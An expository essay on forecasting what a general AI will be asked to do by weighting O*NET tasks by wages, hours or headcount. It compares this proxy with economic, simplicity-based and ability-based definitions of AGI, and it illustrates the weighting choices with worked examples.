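# Using Paid Work to Predict What a General AI Will Be Asked to Do

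## Where the idea comes from and the terms it uses

General AI, usually called AGI (artificial general intelligence), is an AI system that can do most kinds of intellectual work that people do. Definitions differ, and several of those below also include manual work. Developers cannot train or test such a system on everything, so they have to choose some problems, and their choice amounts to a guess about what people will ask the finished system to do. A common guess is that the requests will resemble the work people already do for pay.

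Makers who never state a guess about what their AI will be asked to do still act on one. *Economic Evaluations of Language Models* (Wan, Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues, 2026) cites a count in which mathematics and coding take up 39.7% of the effort behind existing benchmarks, while the related occupations account for 3.5% of US jobs. (A benchmark is a fixed set of problems with a scoring rule, used to compare AI systems.) Probably few of the people behind those benchmarks meant to forecast demand. Answers in mathematics and code are easy to mark, and that is reason enough to write such problems. But makers who tune a system against these benchmarks will still prepare it best for mathematics and code.

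### Tasks, occupations and the wage bill

The terms for making a more deliberate guess come from labour economics. A task is a unit of work with a recognisable result, such as drafting a contract, and an occupation is a bundle of tasks. The economist David Autor and two co-authors popularised this way of modelling work in 2003. *Estimating time spent on work tasks* (Hatgis-Kessell, Aguirre and colleagues, 2026) explains that the approach is appealing because a new tool rarely takes over a whole job, but changes the cost or speed of particular activities within it. Autor's group found that the American shift away from routine tasks between 1960 and 1998 happened overwhelmingly within occupations and industries, so an economist who tracked only job titles would have missed most of it.

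Almost all empirical work of this kind takes its tasks from O*NET, the US Department of Labor's database of occupations. Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues used a version with 1,016 occupations and 18,796 tasks; O*NET's *Task Statements* lists 18,838 tasks in release 31.0. Each task belongs to exactly one occupation, but O*NET also groups similar tasks from different occupations into 2,087 "detailed work activities". O*NET also surveys people who hold the jobs. A task counts as core if at least 67% of them consider it relevant and their average rating of its importance is at least 3 out of 5. The remaining tasks are supplemental.

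West Virginia University's *Example Career* reproduces the full list of 22 tasks for lawyers. Many consist of reading and writing, including studying statutes and decisions, searching legal records, drafting wills, leases and patent applications, and estimating the likely outcome of a case. Others, including selecting jurors, questioning witnesses, supervising legal assistants, and acting as a trustee or guardian, require a person in the room or someone with legal standing. "Can AI do a lawyer's job?" is therefore a poor question to build a forecast on, because the answer differs across the 22 tasks.

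The Department revises its list of tasks over time. For O*NET 28, *Lawyers*, a page on a careers website, lists 22 tasks, of which 18 are core and 4 supplemental. For release 29.1, *Lawyers* on the same site still lists 22, but 15 are core and 7 supplemental. Presenting cases to judges and juries, selecting jurors, presenting evidence, and preparing briefs and appeals had all moved from core to supplemental. A task about environmental law had been removed, and one about negotiating contracts had been added. If core tasks are given extra weight, the older release therefore makes a lawyer's work look noticeably more centered on the courtroom.

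A deployment task is a problem that users give an AI system once it is in use. It is more specific than an O*NET task because users send what Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues call an instance of a task, such as writing the third chapter of a particular novel, rather than the task itself, such as writing prose. The person asking can also be different. A tenant who pastes a lease into a chatbot and asks what the break clause means has set a deployment task very close to one on O*NET's list for lawyers (interpreting laws and rulings for individuals), without involving or paying a lawyer.

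The last of the basic terms is the wage bill, the total pay of everyone in an occupation:

wage bill = number of workers × average pay

The US had about 747,750 employed lawyers in May 2024, earning a mean of $182,760 each and roughly $137 billion in total, according to the official figures in LawFuel's *Average Lawyer Salary 2026* (2026). A year later, it had 3.9 million fast food and counter workers, earning a mean of $32,150 each and about $125 billion in total, according to the Bureau of Labor Statistics' *Occupational Employment and Wages* (2026). A forecast weighted by number of workers would therefore give fast food and counter work about five times as much weight as legal work, while one weighted by total wages would give legal work slightly more. Both sets of figures are incomplete because the Bureau's survey leaves out the self-employed, unpaid family workers, and partners in unincorporated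 firms, who presumably include many well-paid lawyers.

### From the employment test to the OpenAI Charter

The use of jobs as a yardstick for AI goes back at least to Nils Nilsson, one of the field's early leaders. His 2005 article "Human-Level Artificial Intelligence? Be Serious!" proposed an "employment test" to replace the Turing test, which a machine passes if people conversing with it cannot tell that it is a machine. To pass the employment test, programs must at least have the potential to automate economically important jobs completely. Progress towards human-level AI is measured by how many of these jobs machines can do. Nilsson (2008), in *Human-Level Artificial Intelligence & Cognitive Science*, showed students a sample from a list of more than 1,500 jobs and asked whether machines could do them. The sample was not limited to desk work, and included dishwasher, roofer's helper,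 and marriage and family counselor as well as paralegal, proofreader and computer programmer.

Nilsson first wrote that programs must be able to perform the jobs that humans ordinarily perform. He then loosened the condition, partly because many of today's jobs will disappear anyway, as making buggy whips did. The looser version requires only that we be able to automate the jobs, whether or not anybody does. *What is AGI?*, an essay from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a research nonprofit, quotes this change and sketches how the test might be run. An examiner would draw up a canonical list of important jobs, write a vocational exam for each, and see how many the machine passes. The essay concedes that this is a little unfair, since probably no single human could pass the exams for any long list of jobs.

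Other researchers adopted the idea largely because the alternatives were worse. Adams, Arel and colleagues (2012), in *Mapping the Landscape of Human-Level Artificial General Intelligence*, thought human intelligence too varied for any comprehensive, fine-grained measurement. They settled on Nilsson's standard, that most of the tasks humans perform for pay could be automated, as a pragmatic goal. Nilsson wanted to reach it with educable systems that learn jobs, not with a special-purpose program for each. *Generative AI vs. AGI* (2023) also classes this as a pragmatic definition and contrasts it with Turing's. Both compare machines with people, but Nilsson cared only whether a machine could do the useful things people do, not whether it could pass for a person. *Digital Labor and the Inconspicuous Production of Artificial Intelligence* (2024) objects that a test built on conspicuous, paid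 jobs ignores unpaid and unnoticed labour, including the digital labour that goes into AI itself.

Surveys of AI researchers use similar wording. Katja Grace and colleagues, who have polled authors at machine-learning conferences since 2016, ask when "high-level machine intelligence" will arrive, meaning that unaided machines can do every task better and more cheaply than human workers. They ask separately about full automation of labour, meaning that machines can do every occupation better and more cheaply. Like Nilsson's test, both questions are about what machines could do, not whether they will be adopted. The two dates should be close, since an occupation is a bundle of tasks, but the combined forecast in the 2023 survey gave a 50% chance of high-level machine intelligence by 2047 and of full automation of labour only by 2116. This gap of almost seventy years suggests that answers about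 "all work" depend heavily on whether respondents picture tasks or jobs.

The best-known economic definition of AGI comes from OpenAI's Charter, published in April 2018, which defines it as "highly autonomous systems that outperform humans at most economically valuable work". This definition is stricter than Nilsson's in one respect, since the systems must outperform people and not merely replace them. It is also vaguer, because OpenAI doesn't specify what "most" is a share of. The largest US occupation by headcount is home health and personal care aides, with 4.3 million employees, and eight of the ten largest occupations pay below-average wages, according to the Bureau of Labor Statistics. A system could therefore outperform humans across more than half of the wage bill without matching the majority of workers. "Economically valuable" is also vague, since a parent's unpaid childcare has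 economic value but appears in no payroll.

In 2023, Mustafa Suleyman, a co-founder of the AI company DeepMind, proposed a "modern Turing test" that does not use a list of jobs. It asks an AI to turn $100,000 of seed money into $1 million (Fortune, 2023). The instruction, as quoted in Analytics India Magazine, specifies a retail web platform and allows a few months. Suleyman's stated aim, in a column cited by Information Age, was to find out whether a machine can make a meaningful impact in the world, not whether it is intelligent as such. The AI is judged by the money it makes and has to work out for itself which tasks the goal requires, presumably choosing a product, finding a supplier and winning customers. Passing would be good evidence that the AI can plan but weak evidence about its ability to do nursing or legal work, and luck could decide the result of a single run.

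### The AGI clause in the Microsoft contract

For several years, an economic definition of AGI had legal force, or at least was expected to. When Microsoft invested in OpenAI in 2019, OpenAI announced that it would license some of its "pre-AGI technologies" to Microsoft. *Tracking the history of the now-deceased OpenAI Microsoft AGI clause* (Willison, 2026) traces the clause under which Microsoft would lose its commercial rights to OpenAI's technology once OpenAI achieved AGI. A great deal of money therefore depended on a term that no court could readily apply.

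A 2023 agreement between OpenAI and Microsoft defined AGI by profit, according to a December 2024 report by The Information. OpenAI would reach AGI only when it had developed systems able to generate the maximum total profits its earliest investors were entitled to, about $100 billion. Profit is easier to audit than the ability to do "most economically valuable work", but it doesn't measure how much of that work a system can do. A narrow product with hundreds of millions of subscribers might earn $100 billion, while a system that could do nearly every job might earn far less if competitors sold equally good ones at cost.

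In October 2025 the companies changed their agreement so that an independent panel of experts would have to verify any declaration of AGI by OpenAI. On 27 February 2026 they stated jointly that the contractual definition and process were unchanged, but two months later they amended the agreement again. The amendment, announced on 27 April (OpenAI, 2026), gives Microsoft a non-exclusive licence through 2032 and continues OpenAI's revenue-share payments through 2030, "independent of OpenAI's technology progress". The announcement does not mention AGI. Willison took the quoted phrase to mean that the AGI clause no longer applied, and The Decoder reported that the clause was gone. A day before the amendment, Altman (2026) restated OpenAI's mission in *Our principles* as ensuring that AGI benefits all of humanity, without the Charter's words about economically valuable work.

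### Definition, measure and forecast

Writers have used paid work to define AGI, to measure progress, and to predict what people will ask an AI to do. They easily switch between these uses, but an argument that is sound for one can fail for another.

The Charter's sentence defines a word as OpenAI uses it. Critics can call the definition vague or badly chosen, but no discovery about users' habits could prove it false. The profit test was also a definition, of a kind lawyers needed.

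MIRI's battery of vocational exams is meant to measure ability, so the items must be varied, hard enough and possible to mark, and scores from different years must be comparable. The items don't have to be work that anyone will ever want done. As Nilsson's remark about buggy whips shows, learning to make a good one would be a fair sign of a machine's ability even if nobody bought them any more. Because he tested for capability alone, Nilsson could set aside the question of which jobs would survive.

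A forecast of what people will ask AI to do has to account for changes in demand. If nobody will want buggy whips, a forecast that includes them is wrong, and a developer who trusts it will work on the wrong things. *Modeling Progress in AI* (2015) argues that economically relevant models of AI progress have to consider the demand for intelligence as well as the supply. Ernest Davis, a computer scientist writing for the OECD, argues that measurements of human-level ability may be irrelevant to predicting how people will use AI, because a new technology often transforms a whole process instead of doing what people did in it. The same caution applies to GDPval, OpenAI's benchmark of professional work from 44 occupations, which could be an excellent measure and still a poor guide to what users will request.

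The paid-work proxy is the assumption that the tasks people now do for pay stand in for the deployment tasks of a future general AI. It is a forecast, so unlike a definition, it can turn out to be false. Applied to the law, it implies that people will ask a general AI to draft leases and assess cases in roughly the proportions in which clients now pay for that work. It leaves out requests from people who would never have hired a lawyer, such as a tenant asking about a break clause.

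## Why payment might predict what a general AI is asked to do

The case for the paid-work proxy rests on four premises:

1. People deploy AI where somebody gains from it.
2. Wages show what people will give to have a task done.
3. People will still want most of today's tasks once general AI exists.
4. A buyer of labour will hand the same task to a machine.

None of the four is exactly true, and they fail for different tasks and by different amounts. If all four were exactly true, developers could predict future requests by listing the tasks people are paid to do.

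### Testing the premises

Firms pursue profit, so they tend to replace labour with AI when AI does a task more cheaply or better. *AI and the Economy* (2026) gives this standard account and adds that the size of the effect depends on relative cost, the quality of the AI's output, regulation, consumer preferences and how routine the task is. Pay data cover only the labour part of relative cost.

The wage bill can mislead even about how much employers would save by using AI. US lawyers and US fast food and counter workers have similar wage bills, about $137 billion and $125 billion. Suppose, unrealistically, that AI could do all the work of both groups for $10 an hour. A lawyer's hour costs about $88 and a counter worker's about $15, so employers would save roughly $121 billion on lawyers and $44 billion on counter workers. Cheap labour weakens the incentive to automate. *AI-Driven Transformation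 of Digital Platform Work* (2026), which draws on online freelancing in Kenya, argues that the effects of automation will be delayed in many parts of the gig economy as long as platform labour stays cheap and firms are slow to adopt error-prone tools.

Somebody also has to check the AI's work. *Some Simple Economics of AGI* (2026) argues that verification becomes the scarce resource as AI agents take on longer tasks with higher stakes. Suppose a person would charge W for a task, checking the AI's attempt costs C, and the attempt is usable with probability p. If it isn't, the person does the whole task. Ignoring the price of the AI, the expected cost is C + (1 − p)W, so trying the AI first saves money only if C is less than pW. For a $350 task with a 50% chance of success, checking must cost less than $175. If a contract's flaws would emerge only in a lawsuit years later, checking it may cost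 too much to meet this condition, however much lawyers earn.

A wage is better evidence of demand than an opinion poll, because somebody paid it. But the buyer might have been willing to pay far more. Home care aides, for example, earn little partly because many people can do the job, not because their clients could easily manage without them. And when nobody pays to have a problem solved, there is no wage to show how much people want it solved.

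Wages are also paid for whole jobs, so a forecaster has to divide them among tasks. In *GDPval*, the paper on OpenAI's benchmark of professional work, Patwardhan, Dias and colleagues (2025) multiplied the estimated hours for each task by the median hourly wage in its occupation. This is sensible, but it values every hour of a lawyer's day equally, whether the lawyer is negotiating a settlement or filing papers. Today's wages also reflect a world in which only people can do most of the work. *Some Simple Economics of AGI* predicts that pay for complex tasks with measurable results will fall rapidly towards the cost of computing, however much training those tasks once required.

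The assumption that people will still want most of today's tasks done is safer over a few years than over a few decades, because AI will make some tasks pointless and create others.

Some direct evidence supports the remaining premise, that buyers will hand the same task to a machine. *Payrolls to Prompts* (Stevens, 2026) tracked what firms spent on freelance marketplaces such as Upwork and on AI providers such as OpenAI. Stevens works for Ramp, which handles business payments. According to Ramp's *AI's first substitution*, the marketplaces' share of total spending fell from 0.66% in late 2021 to 0.14% in the third quarter of 2025, as firms moved money to AI. The series starts a year before ChatGPT came out, so part of the fall may have other causes. The premise is also most likely to hold for freelancing, because a firm can let a freelancer's contract expire without severance, and because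 freelance work already comes as separate tasks, such as writing a blog post or designing a logo, while an employee's tasks are harder to separate.

Even among freelancers, AI doesn't always replace the person. *AI and jobs. A review of theory, estimates, and evidence* (2025) reports that language-heavy work is more exposed to substitution, while technical work tends to benefit from AI as a complement. It cautions that freelance marketplaces are a small segment of the labour market. A client who still hires a programmer doesn't ask an AI to do the job, but the programmer may ask one to explain why a test fails or to write a single function. Nobody bought those pieces separately, so payment here predicts the field the requests come from better than it predicts their size and form.

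Some buyers may refuse on principle to use AI for certain work. Harvard Business School AI Institute's *Drawing the Line on AI Usage in the Workplace* describes a 2025 survey by Simon Friis and James Riley of 2,357 US adults, covering 940 occupations. Participants rated a sample of occupations twice, first for AI as it was then and again for AI that outperforms people at lower cost. The share of occupations for which the public supported automation rose from 30% to 58%. A better and cheaper AI made no difference to views on automating the work of clergy, childcare workers and therapists. Friis and Riley consider only a small subset of occupations off-limits in this way, so most of the resistance seems to be about performance. *Scenarios for the Transition to AGI* (2024), an economic model of automation, also allows for society choosing not to automate tasks that it could. But people may still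 use AI for work they don't want automated. Someone who objects to replacing therapists might still talk to a chatbot about a bad week.

The argument from payment is therefore most convincing for expensive work that is easy to check, that clients already buy piece by piece, and that few people mind giving to a machine. It probably applies well to technical translation but poorly to pastoral care.

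### Why some weighting is unavoidable

Suppose a developer accepts the premises only in part, and would prefer not to decide which tasks matter more. Comparing two systems is enough to force the decision. System X succeeds on 90% of software tasks and 20% of care-planning tasks, while system Y succeeds on 60% of each. The overall score is the weighted average:

| Weight on software / care planning | System X | System Y |
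|---|---|---|
| 70 / 30 | 0.69 | 0.60 |
| 50 / 50 | 0.55 | 0.60 |
| 30 / 70 | 0.41 | 0.60 |

X leads only if software gets more than four-sevenths (about 57%) of the weight. Equal weights put Y ahead, but they are no more neutral than other weights, since they amount to a guess that people will want the two kinds of help equally often. Leaving care planning out of the test is the same as giving it a weight of zero.

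Weights change published results too. Under a common scheme that counts supplemental tasks half as much as core tasks, 44% of a massage therapist's tasks are exposed to AI, meaning AI could do them or speed them up. Examples include keeping treatment records and referring clients to other therapists. Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues estimate that these exposed tasks take up only 16% of the therapist's working time. When they reweighted all occupations by time, 11 of the 25 most exposed occupations changed.

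### Universal intelligence: weighting by simplicity

One way around the problem is to test a system on everything and derive the weights from mathematics. In *Universal Intelligence*, Legg and Hutter (2007) define intelligence as "an agent's ability to achieve goals in a wide range of environments". An environment is anything that sends the agent observations and rewards and receives its actions. One of their examples is a game of guessing how many of two tossed coins will land heads. Legg and Hutter include every environment a computer program can describe, provided the total reward never exceeds 1.

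There are infinitely many such environments, so equal weights are impossible. If each had the same positive weight, the weights would add up to infinity, and if each had zero weight, every agent would score zero. Legg and Hutter favour simple environments instead. The universal intelligence of an agent π is

Υ(π) = Σ 2^(−K(μ)) × V(π, μ)

where the sum runs over all the environments μ, and V(π, μ) is the total reward the agent can expect in μ. K(μ) is the Kolmogorov complexity of μ, the length in bits of the shortest program that describes it. Each additional bit halves the weight, so an environment that takes 20 bits to describe counts 1/1,024 as much as one that takes 10.

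These weights follow Occam's razor, the principle of preferring the simplest explanation that fits the data. Most people continue 2, 4, 6, 8 with 10, although a more complicated polynomial fits the same four numbers and gives 58. Legg and Hutter want a measure that, on average, rewards agents for choosing as most people do. The measure also penalises narrowness, so Deep Blue, IBM's chess computer, which excels in one environment with a small weight and fails elsewhere, ranks below a crude learner that keeps a table of which actions have earned rewards.

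Legg and Hutter hoped to avoid a weakness of human intelligence tests, whose designers' culture and values influence which problems they choose and how they weight them. They succeeded only partly, because K depends on the reference machine, roughly the programming language used to write the descriptions, and choosing a different one can change which of two agents ranks higher. They expect this to matter little for highly intelligent agents, but admit that no elegant solution exists. K is also impossible to compute exactly, so any practical test could only approximate the measure.

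The economists Dominitz and Manski (2025), in *A Decision Theoretic Perspective on Artificial Superintelligence*, reject the appeal to Occam's razor. They find "simplicity" vague, and know of no serious foundation for believing that simpler environments are more likely to be the true ones. They accept that simplicity can be well defined and relevant for the much narrower purpose of comparing how much computation algorithms need. Legg and Hutter could reply that they are defining intelligence, not describing the world. This is a fair defence of a definition, but Legg and Hutter also treat the weights as prior probabilities.

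The simplicity weights would be very bad at predicting requests. A short program can describe the coin game, but describing the job of drafting a lease requires English, property law and a landlord's wishes, which must take at least thousands of extra bits. Each extra bit halves the weight, so drafting the lease would get almost no weight compared with the coin game.

### Pragmatic general intelligence: leaving the weights open

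Goertzel (2021), in *The General Theory of General Intelligence*, keeps the weighted sum but does not insist on simplicity. Goertzel, a long-standing AGI researcher, also separates goals from environments, since people can want many different things in the same setting. The pragmatic general intelligence of an agent π is

Π(π) = Σ ν(μ) × γ(g, μ) × τ(g, μ, T) × V(π, μ, g, T)

summed over environments μ, goals g and periods of time T. The first factor, ν(μ), is the weight of the environment, and γ(g, μ) is the weight of the goal within that environment. The factor τ is 1 if it makes sense to judge this goal over a period as long as T, and 0 otherwise, so nobody marks a lawsuit after five minutes. V is how far the agent can expect to achieve the goal in that period. Whoever uses the measure has to supply ν and γ.

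The paid-work proxy is one way to set γ. If the environment is a law office, γ for drafting leases could be the share of the office's paid time spent drafting them. The wage bill can also help set ν, the weight given to law offices relative to hospitals. But it doesn't include details of the environment itself, such as which files the lawyer has available or how vague the client's instructions are. The comparison of X and Y applies the formula to one environment and two goals, with weights of 70 and 30.

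Goertzel defines two related measures. Efficient pragmatic general intelligence divides each achievement by the computing resources it took. This suits a forecast based on who gains, because a system that succeeds but costs too much to run will attract few buyers. Intellectual breadth measures how evenly an agent's competence is spread across contexts, using entropy, a standard measure of how spread out a distribution is. If the contexts have equal weights and take equal computing resources, system X has a breadth of about 0.68 bits and system Y has 1 bit, the maximum for two contexts. A system that succeeded on only 10% of each kind of task would also have 1 bit, because breadth doesn't measure how able a system is.

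We could also fill in γ using other sources, such as records of what people already ask AI systems. An advantage of pay data is that they exist before the AI does. Patwardhan and colleagues make a similar point about testing, noting that electricity, airplanes and computers took years or decades to spread through the economy, so adoption figures lag behind what a technology can do. Usage records also reflect the limits of the system people were using, because few people keep asking for things it does badly. Pay data don't have that bias, but they have the opposite one, since they reflect what people ask of other people.

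### Weighting human abilities instead of tasks

AGI can also be defined without a list of work. *A Definition of AGI* (Hendrycks, Song and colleagues, 2025) defines it as an AI that matches or exceeds the cognitive versatility and proficiency of a well-educated adult. Its list of abilities comes from the Cattell-Horn-Carroll theory, a model of human cognition built on more than a century of statistical analysis of test results. The ten broad abilities include general knowledge, mathematics, working memory, visual processing and speed, and each counts for 10% of the score. Of two models that newer ones have since replaced, GPT-4 (2023) scored 27% and GPT-5 (2025) scored 57%. Both got zero for long-term memory storage, the ability to keep learning new information.

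The weights matter as much here as they do for tasks. If knowledge, reading and writing, and mathematics each counted for 20% and the other seven abilities shared the remaining 40%, GPT-5's score would be 74% instead of 57%. If memory storage alone counted for 40%, the score would be 38%. Hendrycks and colleagues chose equal weights to favour breadth, and concede that other weightings could be reasonable. They also warn that a system could score 90% overall and still be functionally impaired by having no long-term memory. *From Checklists to Clusters* (Reynolds, 2025) mainly objects that equal weights treat a complete lack of memory as no worse than a complete lack of speed, although a system that retains nothing between sessions lacks something essential to general intelligence.

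The result also depends on how the scores are combined, not just on their weights. *A Coherence-Based Measure of AGI* (2025) compares models under a range of aggregation rules, on the grounds that a severe weakness in one ability usually impairs the whole. For instance, if the ten scores were multiplied instead of added, GPT-5's zero for memory would make its overall score zero.

The ability-based approach has one advantage over the paid-work proxy, which is that a list of abilities should go out of date more slowly than a list of jobs, because reasoning and memory will probably be useful whatever people ask for. But the approach does not predict what people will ask for, and Hendrycks and colleagues say that their measure is not a direct predictor of automation. A developer who can improve only one of memory and speed still needs a forecast of tasks to choose between them. Memory matters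 more if many requests will involve following a patient's care over several months, but speed may matter more if most will be live translation.

### Is economic value the wrong yardstick?

One objection is that economic value is not a cognitive property. Aguilera Briones (2026), in *Definitional alignment before capability alignment*, points out that a system can displace a worker because it is cheap and operates at large scale, even if it doesn't match human cognition. A system can also match human cognition in areas where no labour market exists. Hendrycks and colleagues make a similar point about the iPhone, which generates billions of dollars without being generally intelligent. Aguilera Briones says the best defence of the economic approach is that it measures what society cares about, which is the effect of AI on work.

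Another objection is that using economic value is itself a value judgement. Blili-Hamelin, Hancox-Li and Smart (2024), in *Unsocial Intelligence*, call intelligence a "thick" concept, one that both describes and evaluates, as "health" does. They argue that OpenAI's definition of AGI by "economically valuable work" assumes that other kinds of work are worth less, and that leaving out physical tasks is also a value judgement. They don't think such choices can or should be avoided, but they want developers to state them openly and let the public help make them.

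A forecaster can accept both objections and still use payment to predict demand, because doing so requires neither a definition of intelligence nor a judgement of what the work is really worth. Aguilera Briones allows that an economic measure may be appropriate for forecasting effects on labour, as long as nobody presents it as a direct measure of cognition.

The value-judgement objection is stronger when someone uses the forecast to decide what to build. A landlord may pay a lawyer thousands of dollars to draft a lease, while a hundred tenants each want to know what one clause means and would pay nothing. Weighting tasks by money ranks the landlord's lease above the tenants' question, and counting requests reverses the order. Both could be accurate forecasts, one of spending and the other of use. A developer who chooses what to build by spending gives the landlord's wishes more weight because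 the landlord can pay, and has to justify that choice with something other than the forecast's accuracy.

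## Choosing a list of tasks and deciding how much each counts

To forecast an AI's tasks from paid work, a developer has to choose a list of tasks, decide whether to include physical work, decide how much each task counts, and test how much the resulting ranking depends on those choices. The list comes first because a task missing from it cannot be given any weight later.

### Choosing the inventory

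O*NET is the usual choice. *Indexing the Impact of AI within the O*NET System* (Putka, Voss and Lewis, 2026), a review written for the O*NET programme, looked closely at 19 studies of AI's impact on work and found that 16 used O*NET data. A forecaster who uses O*NET must also choose a level of detail. The 2,087 detailed work activities are easier to handle than the nearly 19,000 tasks, but they can hide whether the work is physical. *GPTs are GPTs* (Eloundou, Manning and colleagues, 2023) gives the example of executing sales or other financial transactions, an activity shared by online merchants and gambling cage workers (casino cashiers). The merchant does this on a computer, but the cashier probably does it face to face. The task list distinguishes the two jobs, because the merchant emails customers to confirm orders while the cashier cashes customers' cheques.

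O*NET's overall picture of US work seems about right. Bick, Blandin and colleagues (2026), in *What Work Does Generative AI Do*, surveyed workers about their ten most important tasks. The share of work that went to each task was similar to the share calculated from O*NET and the sizes of occupations.

But O*NET covers only the US, and general AI will have users everywhere. Even if nurses did the same tasks in every country, countries differ in how many nurses, farmers and programmers they have, so US weights would be wrong elsewhere. The tasks may also differ between countries. Tijdens and Visintin noted in *What do workers do?* (2016) that nobody had yet tested on a large scale whether occupations in the international classification refer to the same work activities.

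The list is also slow to change. According to O*NET's *Appendix 4. Content Updates Since Release 4.0*, the yearly main releases from 25.0 to 30.0 each contained new task ratings for only 78 to 100 of the 923 occupations for which O*NET collects data. At that pace, updating the ratings for every occupation would take about ten years. O*NET reports that release 31.0, from August 2026, has new ratings for 205 occupations, a pace that would shorten the cycle to four or five years. O*NET counts all 923 occupations as updated in 2025, but that count includes changes to any part of an occupation's profile, such as its related occupations. Descriptions of working conditions lag as well. O*NET's *What's New?* (2026) announced only in September that a future release would cover remote work and digital collaboration.

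O*NET is now more likely to drop unusual tasks. Until release 28.3, it kept a task if at least 10% of workers in the occupation considered the task relevant. Since release 29.0 the minimum has been 25%, so a task that one worker in five does can disappear from the list. This makes more sense for a careers database than for predicting requests, since people may well want help with tasks they rarely do.

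Job adverts are a possible alternative to O*NET. They are more current and show how jobs within an occupation differ. But Putka and colleagues warn that adverts follow no common standard of quality and often market the job rather than describe it systematically. Adverts also cover only the jobs that employers are trying to fill.

Neither source covers the work that falls between tasks. Industrial psychologists distinguish task performance from contextual performance, such as helping a colleague or keeping a team working smoothly. Putka and colleagues point out that studies of AI's impact have mostly ignored the second kind, and that doing a job well may take more than doing each of its tasks well. Suppose an accountant notices that a figure in this month's forecast contradicts last month's audit. The task list may include preparing the forecast and doing the audit, but probably not noticing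 the contradiction. Eloundou and colleagues concede that their analysis largely fails if tasks are not a valid description of how people do most of their work. A task-based forecast of what people will ask an AI to do would have the same problem, and would probably underestimate how often they want it to keep track of a whole project.

### Deciding on physical work and choosing weights

Whether to include physical work depends on the developer's definition of general AI. If that definition covers only intellectual work, the developer should remove individual tasks rather than whole occupations. Removing massage therapists would also remove the task of keeping treatment records, and keeping everything lawyers do would include questioning witnesses.

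The developer then has to choose the weights. Consider an invented economy with three tasks, each done by a different group of full-time workers:

- Software repair: 2 million workers spend 30% of their time on it and earn $60 an hour.
- Record-keeping: 10 million workers spend 10% of their time on it and earn $20 an hour.
- Personal care: 5 million workers spend 60% of their time on it and earn $18 an hour.

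Multiplying workers by time gives the equivalent of 0.6 million, 1 million and 3 million people doing nothing else. Multiplying again by hourly pay gives $36 million, $20 million and $54 million for each hour that everyone is at work. The shares are:

| Weighting | Software repair | Record-keeping | Personal care |
|---|---|---|---|
| Number of tasks | 33% | 33% | 33% |
| Workers | 12% | 59% | 29% |
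| Hours | 13% | 22% | 65% |
| Wages | 33% | 18% | 49% |
| Wages, digital work only | 64% | 36% | – |

Each of the three tasks makes up at least 59% of the total in one of the rows, although the facts about the economy are the same in every row.

The main advantage of simply counting tasks is that it needs no further data. But the result depends on how finely the inventory divides each job. O*NET lists 22 tasks for lawyers and 17 for software developers, so a simple count gives legal work more weight, even though the US has far more software developers than lawyers.

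Counting workers is a reasonable way to predict how many people will ever want a certain kind of help. In the example, 10 million people keep records and might occasionally ask an AI about them. But someone who keeps records for 10% of the day counts as much as someone who does it all day.

Weighting tasks by hours worked is better for predicting how much work people could hand over, and it counts an aide's hour the same as a programmer's. Weighting by wages is better for predicting what employers will spend, for the same reasons that support using paid work as a proxy in general. A developer who expects to charge by results might therefore choose wages, while one planning a free public service might prefer hours.

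Another option is to weight by contribution to GDP, which includes profits and other income as well as pay. *Joules-to-GDP* (Zeinali, Saad-Falcon and colleagues, 2026), a study of how much economic value AI systems produce per unit of energy, multiplies each sector's share of GDP by the occupation's share of employment within that sector. If a sector produced 10% of GDP and nurses were a fifth of its workers, nursing would get a weight of 2% before any rescaling. This method accounts for sectors that produce a lot with few workers, but it gives a surgeon and a porter in the same sector equal weight. GDPval chooses sectors by GDP and then occupations by total pay.

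Zeinali and colleagues leave wages out of their weights because they already use wages to value the hours in each task, as GDPval does, and would otherwise count them twice. An hour's work at $60 is worth three times as much as an hour's work at $20, but if the weights were also proportional to pay, it would count nine times as much.

### Estimating how long people spend on each task

Weighting by hours or wages requires knowing the share of working time that goes to each task. O*NET surveys workers on how often they do a task, but not on how long it takes. *Measuring the Intensive Margin of Work* (Bouquet and Sheffi, 2026) converts the answers for 12,495 tasks into each task's share of its occupation. These are shares of time only if every task within an occupation takes equally long, but a phone call is usually much quicker than a data analysis.

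Other researchers have used different stand-ins for time, such as how important workers say a task is. Barbers rate both sterilising instruments and cutting hair as important, but they surely spend much longer cutting hair. Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues compare ten earlier studies, which use almost as many weighting schemes. They find that the popular distinction between core and supplemental tasks explains only 1.3% of the variation in their own time estimates.

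Their own method has three steps:

1. They convert O*NET's frequency answers into times per day. "Hourly or more" becomes 7, "several times daily" becomes 2 and "daily" becomes 1. Less frequent answers become fractions, based where possible on the hours and weeks that people in the occupation work. Averaging over the workers surveyed gives each task's expected frequency. Dental hygienists, for example, clean deposits from teeth about six times a day.
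2. They ask GPT-5.2, an OpenAI language model, which of two tasks takes longer to do once, and repeat this for every pair in the occupation. A list of 22 tasks has 231 pairs. They discard answers of "same" or "can't tell", along with any answer to which the model gave a probability below 70%. They then use the remaining comparisons to rank the tasks from longest to shortest.
3. They use a linear program, a standard method for finding the best solution that satisfies a set of linear constraints, to choose the durations.

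If f is a task's daily frequency and w is how many hours it takes to do once, the program chooses the values of w that

maximise w(longest) − w(shortest)

subject to Σ f × w = 7

with every task taking at least a fixed amount longer than the next one in the ranking. A task's time share is then f × w / 7. The total is seven hours and not eight, to allow for lunch, breaks and work that O*NET doesn't list. If a manager in fact spends three hours a day on unlisted coordination, the estimates for the listed tasks will be too high.

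The team first tried asking a language model directly how long each task takes. When they combined its answers with O*NET's figures for how often each task is done, the total was more hours than people work.

In an invented example, an office worker answers seven calls, updates a file twice and writes one report each day. An update must take at least half an hour longer than a call, and the report at least half an hour longer than an update. The program gives the calls no time, each update half an hour and the report six hours. As written, the equations always give the quickest task zero, because any minutes taken from it can go to the longest task. But the constraints also allow 20 minutes for each call, 70 for each update and 140 for the report, which divides the day evenly among the three kinds of task.

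With only three tasks, then, the ranking does little to determine how long each one takes. The required gaps between durations take up much more of the day when there are about twenty tasks. In 64% of occupations, no solution satisfied every constraint, so Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues dropped constraints, starting with those on the quickest task, until the program found a solution. Their conclusions stayed much the same when they changed the objective to make the time shares as even as possible.

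They also measured how much a solution could differ from the one they report and still meet the constraints. Across 876 occupations, the most different solution they found was on average 1.5 hours away, measured as a Euclidean distance over all the tasks. Moving a little over an hour from one task to another would produce a difference of that size.

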